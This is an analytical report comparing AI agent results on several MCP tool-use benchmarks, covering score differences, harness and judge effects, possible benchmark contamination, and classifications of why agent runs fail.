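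Adding tasks doesn't correct errors that affect the whole suite, such as a lenient judge. *MCP-Atlas* reports a pass rate of 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in one set of results, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and 69.8% in another, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Both sets cover 1,000 tasks. If the tasks are the same, task sampling can't explain the 7.5-point difference, which must come from the judge, the harness, the live servers or variation between the model's runs.

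## Failure rates in 2025 and results since

In 2025, GPT-5 failed about half the tasks in each of the three suites that report success rates. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 21% of LiveMCPBench's tasks but more than 70% of those in MCP-Universe and MCPMark. The table gives the published results for seven models that at least three of the four suites tested:

| Model | LiveMCPBench | MCP-Universe | MCPMark | MCP-Bench (0 to 1) |
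|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.63% | 43.72% | 52.56% | 0.749 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.95% | 29.44% | 28.15% | 0.681 |
| o3 | – | 26.41% | 25.39% | 0.715 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.05% | 22.08% | 15.75% | 0.690 |
| GLM-4.5 | – | 24.68% | 15.55% | 0.668 |
| Kimi K2 | – | 19.05% | 21.85% | 0.629 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 11.26% | 4.72% | 0.692 |

The MCPMark column gives pass@1, with GPT-5 run at medium reasoning effort. MCP-Bench's scores include partial credit, so they can be compared with one another but not with the percentages.

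GPT-5 leads on every benchmark except LiveMCPBench, where Claude Sonnet 4 passes 25 more of the 95 tasks than GPT-5. On MCP-Universe, GPT-5 passes 33 more of the 231 tasks than Claude, and on MCPMark it leads by 24 percentage points. All three gaps are too large to be sampling error.

### Why Claude and GPT-5 change places

LiveMCPBench differs from the other suites in its tasks, its harness and its grader, so the scores alone can't show which of these matters.

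The judge's leniency explains only part of Claude's lead. By the annotators' grades, Claude passed about 67 tasks instead of 75, still 17 more than the 50 the judge gave GPT-5. The judge passed 89% of the Claude runs that people considered successful. If it did the same for GPT-5, those 50 passes would mean at most 56 real successes. Regrading with Qwen2.5-72B also left the gap at 26 points. LLM judges do not always favour Claude either. Wang and colleagues used one for MCP-Bench, and GPT-5 came first.

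Both LiveMCPBench judges used the same key points, however, and some of those points require particular tools. Mo and colleagues report how the two models worked:

| Average per task | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for tools | 2.98 | 2.91 |
| Tool calls | 5.59 | 7.24 |
| Different tools used | 2.71 | 1.77 |

GPT-5 searched as often as Claude and made more calls, but it used fewer different tools. It may have done some tasks by a shorter route and missed key points based on a longer one, or it may have kept trying an unsuitable tool. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

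The subject of the tasks seems a poor explanation for the difference. LiveMCPBench includes many requests for current information, but GPT-5 leads Claude on this kind of work in MCP-Universe, passing 25 web-searching tasks to Claude's 12 and 27 financial tasks to Claude's 22. It also leads Claude on all five MCPMark services. A low effort setting for GPT-5 probably isn't the cause either, because it scored 46.85% on MCPMark even at low effort.

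The need to search for tools is perhaps the most plausible cause. MCP-Universe, MCPMark and MCP-Bench all give the agent its tools at the start, though MCP-Bench adds distractors. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, having to search lowered the score of GPT-5.1, the next model in OpenAI's series, by up to 28 percentage points. A drop that large would be enough to explain Claude's whole lead on LiveMCPBench. But their comparison of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 doesn't show whether Claude's score would drop less, and GPT-5 may not share GPT-5.1's weakness.

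Researchers could help settle the question by giving both models the right tools directly on LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks, and by having annotators grade GPT-5's runs as they did Claude's. Neither experiment seems to have been published, so the cause of the reversal remains unknown.

### One model, several scores

Some later sources give GPT-5 a score of 44.16% on MCP-Universe instead of 43.72%, including *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) and the conference abstract by Luo and colleagues. The two scores correspond to different effort settings on the suite's leaderboard, which lists GPT-5 at 43.72% with medium effort (101 tasks) and 44.16% with high effort (102 tasks).

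The overall results are nearly tied, but they differ more within domains. At high effort, GPT-5 passed three more browser tasks and one more 3D-design task, but three fewer navigation tasks. These differences may well be luck, since each is within the variation expected between two runs.

The harness makes a much larger difference for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The leaderboard by Luo and colleagues, as it stood in November 2025, gives three results for it:

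| Harness | Success rate | Tasks passed, out of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 11.26% | 26 |
| Function calling | 25.54% | 59 |
| HarmonyReAct | 31.17% | 72 |

HarmonyReAct is a version of ReAct, apparently adapted to the message format that OpenAI designed for GPT-OSS-120B. With it, the model passes four more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 does with ordinary ReAct. GPT-OSS-120B therefore came last in the original results mostly because the harness didn't suit it. An unsuitable harness could also explain its 4.72% on MCPMark, though nobody seems to have tested it there with HarmonyReAct.

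Function calling, in which the model uses its provider's built-in format for tool calls, also narrows GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 from 33 tasks to 21. GPT-5 falls from 101 tasks to 97, while Claude rises from 68 to 76.

### Easy finance and hard repositories

Success rates in MCP-Universe vary as much between domains as between models. The leaderboard includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than those in the original paper:

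| Domain (tasks) | GPT-5, ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4, ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4, function calling | Claude Sonnet 4.5, function calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (40) | 67.50% | 55.00% | 77.50% | 80.00% |
| 3D design (19) | 52.63% | 26.32% | 36.84% | 52.63% |
| Web searching (55) | 45.45% | 21.82% | 21.82% | 21.82% |
| Browser automation (39) | 35.90% | 38.46% | 35.90% | 28.21% |
| Location navigation (45) | 33.33% | 22.22% | 22.22% | 26.67% |
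| Repository management (33) | 30.30% | 12.12% | 6.06% | 12.12% |
| All (231) | 43.72% | 29.44% | 32.90% | 35.06% |

In all four columns, finance has the highest success rate and repository management has the lowest. GPT-5 was the only one of the 16 models in the original paper to pass more than 20% of the repository tasks.

Finance is also the domain most sensitive to the harness. Claude Sonnet 4 passed nine more financial tasks with function calling than with ReAct, but one fewer task in total across the other five domains. With the Agents SDK, o3 passed 12 more tasks, eight of them in finance. Some of the apparent weakness in financial analysis therefore came from a poor fit between the model and ReAct. One possible reason is that ReAct allows one tool call per step, while function calling lets a model request several things at once, such as the prices of five shares.

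The repository tasks show no such improvement. GPT-5 passes ten of the 33 in each of three setups: ReAct at medium effort, ReAct at high effort, and function calling. GitHub tasks were also hard for most models on MCPMark, but GPT-5 scored higher there, at 47.83%.

### Local and remote services

Wu and colleagues describe a clear divide in MCPMark between local services (files, PostgreSQL and the browser) and remote ones (Notion and GitHub). Combining their results for the individual services gives these success rates:

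| Model | Local services (76 tasks) | Remote services (51 tasks) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 47.7% | 7.8% | 39.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.2% | 19.1% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5 | 57.9% | 44.6% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 30.3% | 29.4% | 0.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 11.2% | 22.1% | −10.9 |

Most models do better on local services than on remote ones, but the gap varies widely. Claude Opus 4.1 has almost no gap, and GLM-4.5 does better on the remote services. GPT-5 scores higher on GitHub, a remote service, than on the local browser tasks.

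Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap "likely stems from data availability". A company can run a database or file system on its own machines and generate as many practice runs as it wants, whereas Notion and GitHub limit access and the number of requests. This is a conjecture, because the researchers had no access to the models' training data and did not train a model to test it.

They find some indirect support in the effect of reasoning effort. Between low and high effort, GPT-5's success rate rises from 27% to 50% on GitHub and from 37% to 45% on Notion, but hardly changes on PostgreSQL or file tasks. They think reasoning helps a model cope with services it has rarely seen in training. But GPT-5 mini gains most from extra effort on PostgreSQL, a local service, where its success rate rises from 14% to 67%, compared with 9% to 20% on GitHub. GitHub tasks may also just need more planning,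 in which case extra effort would help GPT-5 whether or not it had seen similar tasks.

Their own test of alternative servers suggests that much of Claude Sonnet 4's gap between local and remote tasks comes from how the official servers present their tools. With the same model, tasks and services, but Klavis AI's servers in place of the official ones, Claude's combined success rate on the remote tasks rose from 19% to 33%, almost level with its 34% on local tasks. The training-data explanation could still be partly right if Klavis's tools look more like those Claude saw in training. A better file or database server might also raise the local score and reopen the gap.

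### Where scores stand in late 2026

These are the highest scores available for each suite:

| Suite | Model | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | Scale AI, which runs the benchmark |
| MCPMark-Verified | Kimi K2.7 Code | 81.1% | Moonshot AI, the model's maker |
| MCP-Universe | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.9% | Apparently DeepSeek, the model's maker |
| LiveMCPBench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.95% | The benchmark's makers, in 2025 |
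| MCP-Bench | GPT-5 | 0.749 | The benchmark's makers, in 2025 |

MCP-Atlas is the only one of these benchmarks on which a single organisation has tested many 2026 models in the same way. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI models, runs all 1,000 tasks through its own harness, with 36 servers and 220 tools in total. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 88.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 scores 85.8%.

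The order at the top is uncertain, because each score has a margin of about two points. Scale AI ranks a model below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. By this rule, five models share first place, including Qwen3.8 at 84.5% and GLM 5.3 at 84.2%. (The rule is cautious, and a task-by-task comparison could separate some of them.)

Scores have risen quickly within each company's series:

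| Series | Successive scores on MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.5: 69.8%; 4.6: 76.8%; 4.7: 79.1%; 4.8: 82.2%; 5: 85.8% |
| GPT | 5.1: 50.1%; 5.2: 67.6%; 5.4: 70.6%; 5.5: 75.3%; 5.6 Sol: 81.8% |
| GLM | 4.7: 58.1%; 5.1: 75.6%; 5.2: 77.8%; 5.3: 84.2% |

The failure rate fell from 30% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 14% with Opus 5, and from 50% with GPT-5.1 to 18% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The effort settings differ between some versions, so part of the improvement may come from letting the newer models reason for longer.

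An MCP-Atlas score of 88% is not directly comparable to a score on MCPMark. MCP-Atlas tasks typically need three to six tool calls, while models made an average of 17 on MCPMark, and the MCP-Atlas judge sees only the final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the few models with scores on both MCP-Atlas and one of the 2025 suites, passed 59.5% of the tasks on MCP-Atlas and 35.06% on MCP-Universe.

There is much less evidence for MCPMark. Moonshot reported a score of 81.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code, but the harness is unknown. LLM Reference lists the score under MCPMark-Verified, while LLM Stats, another site that collects benchmark results, lists it under the original benchmark's name on its *MCP-Mark* page. In June 2026, that page listed seven models, all with scores reported by their makers and none with a verified result. Comparing the 81.1% with GPT-5's 52.56% from 2025 therefore probably means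 comparing two different editions of the benchmark.

For MCP-Universe, LLM Stats lists only DeepSeek-V3.2, at 45.9%. This would be 106 of the 231 tasks, only five more than GPT-5 passed in 2025. But it is more than double the 19.91% with ReAct and 15.58% with function calling that Luo and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental version. Without details of DeepSeek's harness, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase comes from the model. Zheng and colleagues' higher scores for GPT-5.1 are not comparable, because they cover only part of the suite.

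LiveMCPBench and MCP-Bench seem to have no published results for the leading models of 2026. Felendler and colleagues used part of MCP-Bench that year, but only with older models. The high 2025 failure rates on these two suites and MCP-Universe are therefore weak evidence of how today's best models would do.

### What besides ability can raise a score

In April 2026, Scale AI adopted a newer judge, began retrying tool calls that failed for temporary reasons, and replaced its limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls. The budget treats models more equally, because the old limit let a model that made several calls per turn do more work than one that made them singly. Scale AI then rescored every model on the leaderboard, and the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 62.3% to 69.8%.

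Opus 5's score of 85.8% is 23.5 points higher than Opus 4.5's old score of 62.3%, but almost a third of that difference comes from the change of method. Readers could easily mistake the whole difference for improvement, because the key findings section of Scale AI's leaderboard page still names Opus 4.5 as the top performer, with its old score. The scores in the table of successive models all use the new method, so they are better evidence that the models themselves improved.

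Repairs to the tasks could have a similar effect on MCPMark-Verified. For repairs alone to raise a model as capable as GPT-5 to 81.1%, they would have to add 28.5 points, the equivalent of 36 of the original 127 tasks. That many faulty tasks would be surprising after the experts' checks, although OSWorld's many fixes show that it is possible. Kimi K2.7 Code is probably a much better agent than the original Kimi K2, which scored 21.85% in 2025, but the published figures can't show how much better.

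Training on the benchmark's tasks is another possibility. Once tasks are public, a company may train on them deliberately or by accident, since copies spread across the web. MCP-Atlas offers a partial test because Scale AI published 500 tasks and kept the other 500 private. It reports scores for the public half and the full set for 20 models, from which the private scores follow:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference in percentage points |
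|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.4% | 82.0% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8% | 77.4% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 75.8% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | 71.2% | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | 9.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.0% | 64.8% | −0.8 |
| o3-pro | 48.8% | 40.2% | 8.6 |

Nineteen of the 20 models score higher on the public tasks than on the unpublished ones, and the average difference across all 20 is 5.6 points. The public tasks may simply be easier. If models scored higher because they had trained on those tasks, newer models should have larger differences than older ones, and they don't consistently do so. OpenAI's o3-pro has one of the largest differences, though it was released in June 2025, probably before Scale AI published the tasks.

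The test can't rule out training on public tasks for every model. GPT-5.4's difference is four points above the average, which could be luck or a small effect of training. The comparison also leaves out Muse Spark 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. A company that trained its model on thousands of similar tasks with the same servers would raise both scores. Whether that is cheating or ordinary improvement depends on whether the model also gets better with servers it wasn't trained on.

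MCPMark, MCP-Universe and LiveMCPBench have no private half, as far as their papers describe, so they don't allow even this partial test.

### No human baseline

None of the five benchmarks seems to report how often people succeed under the same conditions as the models. The students who wrote LiveMCPBench's tasks completed them, and MCPMark's experts completed theirs with an agent's help. This shows only that the tasks were possible, because the writers knew what they were asking for and could correct the task or the script when something went wrong.

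A proper human baseline would require people who had not seen the tasks to attempt them with the same tools and a time limit, graded by the same script or judge. They would probably score below 100%, because they could easily miss a requirement in nearly 300 words of instructions, and a script might reject a sensible result that its author had not expected. Kimi K2.7 Code's 81.1% on MCPMark would be clearly below a human score of 95%, but if people scored 80%, the remaining failures might have as much to do with the tasks as with the model.

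## Why runs fail

A success rate gives the number of failed runs but no reasons. The makers of three benchmarks went back through the failures and sorted them by type:

| Benchmark | Failures sorted | Who or what sorted them | Types | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPMark | Failures by several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wu and colleagues | Implicit, plus five explicit types | Implicit: 52% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures, 84% of GPT-5's at high effort |
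| LiveMCPBench | Failures by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 | Human annotators | Four | Retrieval errors: 50% |
| MCP-Atlas | About 6,900 failures by 20 models | An automated diagnosis | Eleven, in two groups | Cognitive failures: 63.3% |

### Breakdowns and quiet failures

In MCPMark, a failure is implicit if the run ended normally and explicit if something visibly broke down. Wu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of breakdown:

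- **Context overflow:** the conversation grew longer than the model can take in.
- **Turn limit:** the agent used up its turns.
- **Abandonment:** the model decided that the task was impossible.
- **Premature stop:** the model stopped before finishing or before making a necessary call.
- **Malformed call:** the arguments were invalid or the call had the wrong structure.

Models fail in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mostly abandon tasks or stop too soon, and about 10% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures are malformed tool calls. Kimi K2 often hits the turn limit because it repeats the same calls. GPT-5 at high effort has more context overflows than the other models.

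These breakdowns explain surprisingly little of the difference between models. GPT-5 at high effort failed 246 of its 508 runs, and only about 39 of those were breakdowns. If every one of the 39 had succeeded, its success rate would have risen from 52% to 59%. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke down much more often, in roughly 220 runs. But if we leave out all the breakdowns, GPT-5 passed 56% of its remaining runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash 16%. The gap is then 40 percentage points, compared with 43 before. (The runs that broke down may have been on harder tasks, so this is only a rough comparison.)

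Most of the explanation must therefore lie in the implicit failures, but that category is just whatever failures are left over. Wu and colleagues add that possible causes, such as weak planning and trouble with long contexts, can interact, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to any one of them.

### Errors in the search, the call or the thinking

LiveMCPBench's annotators sorted failures by the part of the agent that went wrong, and gave each failed run exactly one type:

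- **Query error (13%):** the agent searched for the wrong thing. In a task to summarise the news and save it as a PDF, it asked for a single tool that does everything, although the collection had separate tools for news and for PDFs.
- **Retrieval error (50%):** the query was reasonable, but the search did not return a suitable tool that was in the collection.
- **Tool error (18%):** the agent found the right tool and called it incorrectly, for example with an argument named "path name" where the tool expected `path`.
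- **Other error (18%):** something else went wrong. In one case a news search timed out and the agent gave up, although its instructions allow up to three repeats of a failed call.

The exact percentages fit 60 runs, split 8, 30, 11 and 11. The annotators judged 60 Claude runs to be failures, so they probably classified all of them. With so few runs, the true share of retrieval errors for these two models could easily be anywhere from 37% to 63%.

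Mo and colleagues write in their abstract that retrieval errors account for nearly half of all failures, but their evidence covers only the two Claude models. The other ten models failed 537 runs by the LLM judge's grades, and nobody classified those failures by cause. Those runs may well have failed for other reasons, because most of these models searched much less than the Claude models, which gave the search system fewer chances to fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, made 1.35 searches per task, less than half as many as Claude Sonnet 4.

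If a perfect search had turned all 30 of Claude's retrieval errors into successes, the two models' combined success rate, as graded by the annotators, would have risen from 68% to 84%. This is an upper limit because an agent that finds the right tool can still misuse it.

The automated diagnosis in *MCP-Atlas* gives each failed task one main type out of eleven. Four types concern tool calls: malformed parameters, the wrong tool, no tool use at all, and failure to recover from an error. The other seven are "cognitive":

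- misunderstanding the task
- combining the results wrongly (faulty synthesis)
- misreading a tool's response
- stopping early
- inventing facts
- making a logical error
- violating a constraint in the request

The diagnosis seems to cover nearly every failure, since 20 models with a mean pass rate of 65.4% on 1,000 tasks would fail about 6,920 times. Across all the models, 36.7% of failures concern tool calls. *MCP-Atlas* concludes that agents now usually fail after they have access to their tools, when they have to decide whether they have enough evidence and put together an answer.

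### Why the shares do not combine

It is tempting to merge the three sets of results into a single ranking of causes. The Leeds request shows why this wouldn't work. Here are four ways to fail it, with the most likely type in each classification:

| What goes wrong | MCPMark | LiveMCPBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search does not return the notes tool | Cannot happen | Retrieval error | Cannot happen |
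| The agent sends "Saturday" as the date and never corrects it | Explicit: malformed call | Tool error | Tool call: malformed parameters |
| The agent gets the forecast but stops before editing the note | Explicit: premature stop | Other error | Cognitive: stopping early |
| The agent writes 21 °C in the note instead of 12 °C | Implicit | Other error | Cognitive: misread response |

MCPMark classifies explicit failures by symptom, while LiveMCPBench classifies failures by the agent component involved. Retrieval errors make up half of LiveMCPBench's list. They are absent from the MCPMark and MCP-Atlas lists because those benchmarks show the model all the available tools from the start. An agent can still pick the wrong tool there, but it doesn't have to search for the right one.

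Failure categories with similar names do not match either. MCPMark classifies stopping early as a visible breakdown, while MCP-Atlas classifies it as a thinking error. If an agent picks the wrong tool and finishes normally, MCPMark counts an implicit failure and MCP-Atlas counts a tool-call failure. MCPMark's 84% and MCP-Atlas's 63.3% therefore measure different things, though both suggest that agents usually fail without an obvious crash.

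Even within one classification, the cause of an error type can be unclear. In one place, Mo and colleagues attribute query errors to the language model's weakness at breaking down tasks; in another, they attribute them to the agent's design. Both explanations are reasonable, since a better model would have requested two tools, and a better harness could have prompted the agent to search again with a narrower query.

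### Calls that fit the schema and still fail

Two of the papers seem to disagree about whether models can use the tools correctly. Wang and colleagues find that basic skills such as following a schema have "largely converged" across models in MCP-Bench, with even mid-sized models scoring above 95%. Luo and colleagues report that models in MCP-Universe often struggle to use the tools correctly.

Luo and colleagues' main example is a tool for historical share prices on the Yahoo Finance server. An agent that wants Microsoft's price on one day might send these arguments (the names are illustrative):

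```json
{
  "ticker": "MSFT",
  "start_date": "2024-03-15",
  "end_date": "2024-03-15"
}
```

The call fits the schema because the tool exists, the arguments have the right names, and all three are strings. It fails when the server runs it because the two dates have to differ. This is probably because the tool returns prices up to but not including the end date, a common convention in programming, so a period with equal dates contains no days.

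MCP-Bench would count this call as having a valid tool name and fitting the tool's schema, but not as running without an error. Most models also score lowest on running calls without errors. For 15 of the 20 models, more than 95% of calls fit the schema, but only five models ran more than 95% of their calls successfully.

Small error rates per call can also affect a large share of runs. For o3, 97.1% of calls run successfully. If errors were independent, a 20-call run would have a 45% chance of at least one failed call. For GPT-5, at 99.1%, the chance would be 17%. The agent can usually read the error and try again, so most of these runs need not fail, but each error uses a turn and lengthens the conversation.

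A call that runs can still have the wrong arguments, so MCP-Bench uses an LLM judge to score the accuracy of the arguments. 98.3% of GPT-4o's calls fit the schema, but its accuracy score is only 0.587. For GPT-5, the figures are 99.3% and 0.749. The judge marks strictly, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean that a quarter of its calls had wrong arguments.

The two findings are compatible because models in 2025 could nearly always format a call correctly but still misjudged what a tool would do with it. It is less clear how often they did this in MCP-Universe, because Luo and colleagues say that models "frequently" set the two dates to the same day but do not give a count.

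### What a tool's description leaves out

The model is only partly to blame for the share-price error. A JSON schema can require a date to be a string in a certain format, but it has no standard way to require one date to come after another. The model can learn that rule only from the tool's description, the error message, or having seen the tool in training.

The server's maintainers could prevent the error by adding a sentence to the description ("the end date itself is not included") or by returning an error message that explains the rule. A better fix would be to make the tool treat two equal dates as a request for one day, so that no model would need the rule.

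The YouTube downloader that LiveMCPBench's search could overlook is a similar case. Mo and colleagues count this as a retrieval error and call for better search systems, but adding the word "MP3" to the tool's description would probably have fixed it too. Many retrieval errors may be caused by incomplete tool descriptions, which none of the four error types covers.

That search depends on the text each tool's developer wrote, so two tools that do the same job can rank far apart in the results because one developer was more thorough.

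Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on MCPMark's GitHub and Notion tasks when Wu and colleagues replaced the official servers, which is some indirect evidence that the presentation of tools causes failures. But that experiment changed the whole server, including the tools themselves and the form of their results. To measure the effect of the tool descriptions alone, someone would have to rewrite only their wording and rerun the same tasks with the same model.

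### Long results

Some tools return far more text than the agent needs. Luo and colleagues single out three of MCP-Universe's servers:

- Google Maps can return detailed information on many places at once.
- Playwright may return the full HTML code of a web page.
- Yahoo Finance returns a row of figures for every trading day in the period requested.

The conversation grows quickly because the harness resends each result on every later turn. Luo and colleagues measured this growth with Claude Sonnet 4 and say it often leads to context window overflow and worse performance on tasks with many steps.

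The agent's choices affect how long the results are. To work out the return on Microsoft shares from January 2023 to January 2025, it needs two prices. If it asks for the whole period, it gets about 500 rows. If it asks for each of the two days separately, it gets much less text, but it may set the start and end dates to the same day, which returns an error. An agent that doesn't know the tool well may then ask for the whole period instead.

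Luo and colleagues tested whether long results cause failures by adding an agent that summarises every result before the main agent reads it. This raised the success rates of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 in navigation, but left them unchanged or lowered them in browser automation and financial analysis.

This pattern may arise because summaries remove details that some tasks need. An agent looking for a café can ignore most of what Google Maps returns about each place. But a summary of a web page may leave out the button that the agent has to click next, and a summary of 500 prices may leave out one of the two that matter. The summariser cannot predict which detail the main agent will need three turns later.

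The experiment therefore does not show whether long results cause the failures. They may harm agents in all three domains, with the summariser doing additional harm in two of them. A fairer test would shorten the results without losing anything relevant, for example by having a person write the summaries or by letting the agent store the full result in a file and search it when needed. MCP-Bench cannot settle the question because its harness summarises the results for every model, so there are no runs without summaries to compare.

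Context overflow is also a poor measure of the harm that long results do, because a model can lose track of a detail well before it reaches the limit. Wu and colleagues would count such a run as an implicit failure.

### Practice with the tools

Luo and colleagues tested their other diagnosis, that models do not know the tools well enough, by adding an exploration phase. In this phase, the model freely tries out the tools to learn what they do. It then uses this knowledge to attempt the tasks with ReAct as usual.

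| Model | Domain | Without exploration | With exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Browser automation | 9 of 39 tasks | 12 of 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Financial analysis | 22 of 40 tasks | 25 of 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | Financial analysis | 16 of 40 tasks | No improvement |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Browser automation | 15 of 39 tasks | Fewer |

Each of the two gains amounts to three tasks. If exploration had no effect and only three tasks changed outcome, all three would change in the same direction one time in four. Neither gain is therefore good evidence by itself. In browser automation, one model improved and the other got worse, which also looks more like chance than a consistent benefit.

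Luo and colleagues suggest that exploration may help agents seek information and reason, but help less when they plan changes of state. The results hardly support this, because GPT-4.1's gain came in browser automation, where an agent constantly changes the state of the page.

Claude completed only three more finance tasks after exploration, but nine more after a change from ReAct to function calling. Exploration should have its clearest effect in finance, because the share-price tool has a rule that a model could discover in a few minutes of practice. Unfamiliar tools probably cause some of the failures there, but apparently fewer than an unsuitable harness does. It would help to know whether the equal-date errors disappeared after exploration, which the success rate can't show because an agent may stop making them and still fail the task for another reason.

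### More time to think

Wu and colleagues varied how much the models reason before they act. The table converts their percentages into runs passed, with each task run four times:

| Service (runs) | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort | Change | Claude Sonnet 4, no extended thinking | Claude Sonnet 4, high effort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (92) | 25 | 46 | +21 | 15 | 26 | +11 |
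| Notion (112) | 41 | 50 | +9 | 24 | 22 | −2 |
| Filesystem (120) | 65 | 63 | −2 | 33 | 28 | −5 |
| Playwright (100) | 45 | 42 | −3 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL (84) | 62 | 61 | −1 | 45 | 42 | −3 |
| All (508) | 238 | 262 | +24 | 143 | 144 | +1 |

Nearly all of GPT-5's gain on GitHub, the largest in the table, has already appeared at medium effort (44 runs).

With more reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on GitHub tasks rises from 16.30% to 28.26%. Small losses on the other services cancel this out, so its overall rate stays at about 28%, and Wu and colleagues describe the model as insensitive to reasoning effort. The GitHub rise is larger than the usual variation between runs, but there are only 23 GitHub tasks, and one of five services could stand out by chance. GPT-5 also gains most on GitHub, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

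If GitHub tasks need more planning, the reason may be that mistakes there are harder to undo. In the ESLint task, an agent that doesn't plan ahead can easily do the steps in the wrong order, whereas an agent that runs a mistaken database query can often just run another. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5 mini gains most on PostgreSQL.

Additional reasoning also improved Claude's results on GitHub about as much as switching to Klavis AI's GitHub server did without it. Perhaps the two changes helped with different tasks. If they helped with the same ones, either a clearer server or a more careful model would have been enough, and naming just one as the cause would be misleading. This is a general problem with giving each failure a single type.

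More reasoning does not help every model. GPT-5 mini succeeds in 42 runs at low reasoning effort and 154 at high effort, while GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the series, succeeds in 4% to 6% of runs at every setting. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on a model's basic capacity and its training.

### Too many calls or too few

The benchmarks' results also seem to conflict on how active an agent should be. In MCPMark, successful runs tend to have fewer, better-chosen tool calls, and failed runs often contain repetitive ones. Kimi K2 averages about 27 turns per task, and its success rate falls in runs longer than 30 turns. In LiveMCPBench, the models that use more tools do better, and Mo and colleagues conclude that models should combine tools more actively.

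Part of the difference comes from what each group compares. Wu and colleagues compare long runs with short ones. Long runs are more common on hard tasks, so they would fail more often even if the extra calls did no harm. Mo and colleagues compare different models' averages on the same tasks, so task difficulty is the same for every model.

Models that use more different tools also tend to fail less often. Across LiveMCPBench's 12 models, success rate correlates more strongly with the number of different tools used (0.89) than with the number of calls (0.73). This fits the idea that trying a second tool helps more than trying the first one again. But much of the pattern comes from the two Claude models, which use the most tools and succeed most often. Without them, the correlation with the number of different tools falls to 0.64, from only ten models. The correlation also doesn't show that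 using more tools would help, because an agent that gives up early will use fewer tools and fail more often.

Claude Opus 4 uses more tools per task than Claude Sonnet 4 (3.40 against 2.71) but succeeds less often. Mo and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns from using more tools, and possibly a build-up of errors. The two models' success rates are so close that this evidence is only suggestive.

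### What newer models still get wrong

The failure analysis in *MCP-Atlas* includes models from 2026, so it can show which problems have lasted. The paper gives each type as a share of a model's failures, and such shares can mislead when the total falls. For example, failed recovery from errors makes up 12.5% of GPT-5.1's failures and 12.9% of GPT-5.2's, but the number of tasks fell from about 62 to 42. The next table therefore combines the shares with the pass rates to give numbers of tasks out of 1,000:

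| Model | Failed tasks | Tool-call failures | Malformed parameters | No tool use | Cognitive failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 499 | 251 | 32 | 114 | 248 |
| GPT-5.2 | 324 | 109 | 15 | 29 | 215 |
| GPT-5.4 | 294 | 70 | 18 | 9 | 224 |
| GPT-5.5 | 247 | 82 | 29 | 32 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 302 | 90 | 19 | 14 | 212 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 232 | 66 | 21 | 10 | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 209 | 72 | 25 | 19 | 137 |

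(Malformed parameters and no tool use are two of the four types of tool-call failure.)

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, tool-call failures fell by 181 and cognitive failures by only 24. The largest single improvement was that the model stopped answering without using its tools. OpenAI's older o3-pro had the same weakness to a greater degree. It made no tool call in 40.1% of its failed tasks, or about 223 of all 1,000 tasks, even though the tasks require outside information that it could get only by calling a tool.

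Malformed parameters still account for 15 to 32 failed tasks per 1,000 in all seven models, with no steady decline. *MCP-Atlas* also lists mismatched time periods among the typical pitfalls of its financial servers, a problem much like the share-price error that Luo and colleagues found in 2025. Some newer models still have trouble recovering from errors, which is the main problem in 12.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, about 25 tasks.

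The largest change is that fewer runs fail because the agent stops early. Stopping early accounts for 41.4% of GPT-5.4's failures (about 122 tasks) but only 3.6% of GPT-5.5's (about 9). For Claude, the share falls from 36.3% with Opus 4.6 (about 84 tasks) to 3.8% with Opus 4.7 (about 8). Total failures fell by only 47 tasks for GPT and 23 for Claude, so other types of failure must have become more common. Faulty synthesis now makes up 19.8% of GPT-5.5's failures and 25.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

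*MCP-Atlas* suggests that the newest models now collect the evidence they need but fail at the harder step of combining it. This is plausible, since an older agent might have stopped after two of four lookups, while a newer one may complete all four and then make a mistake in the answer.

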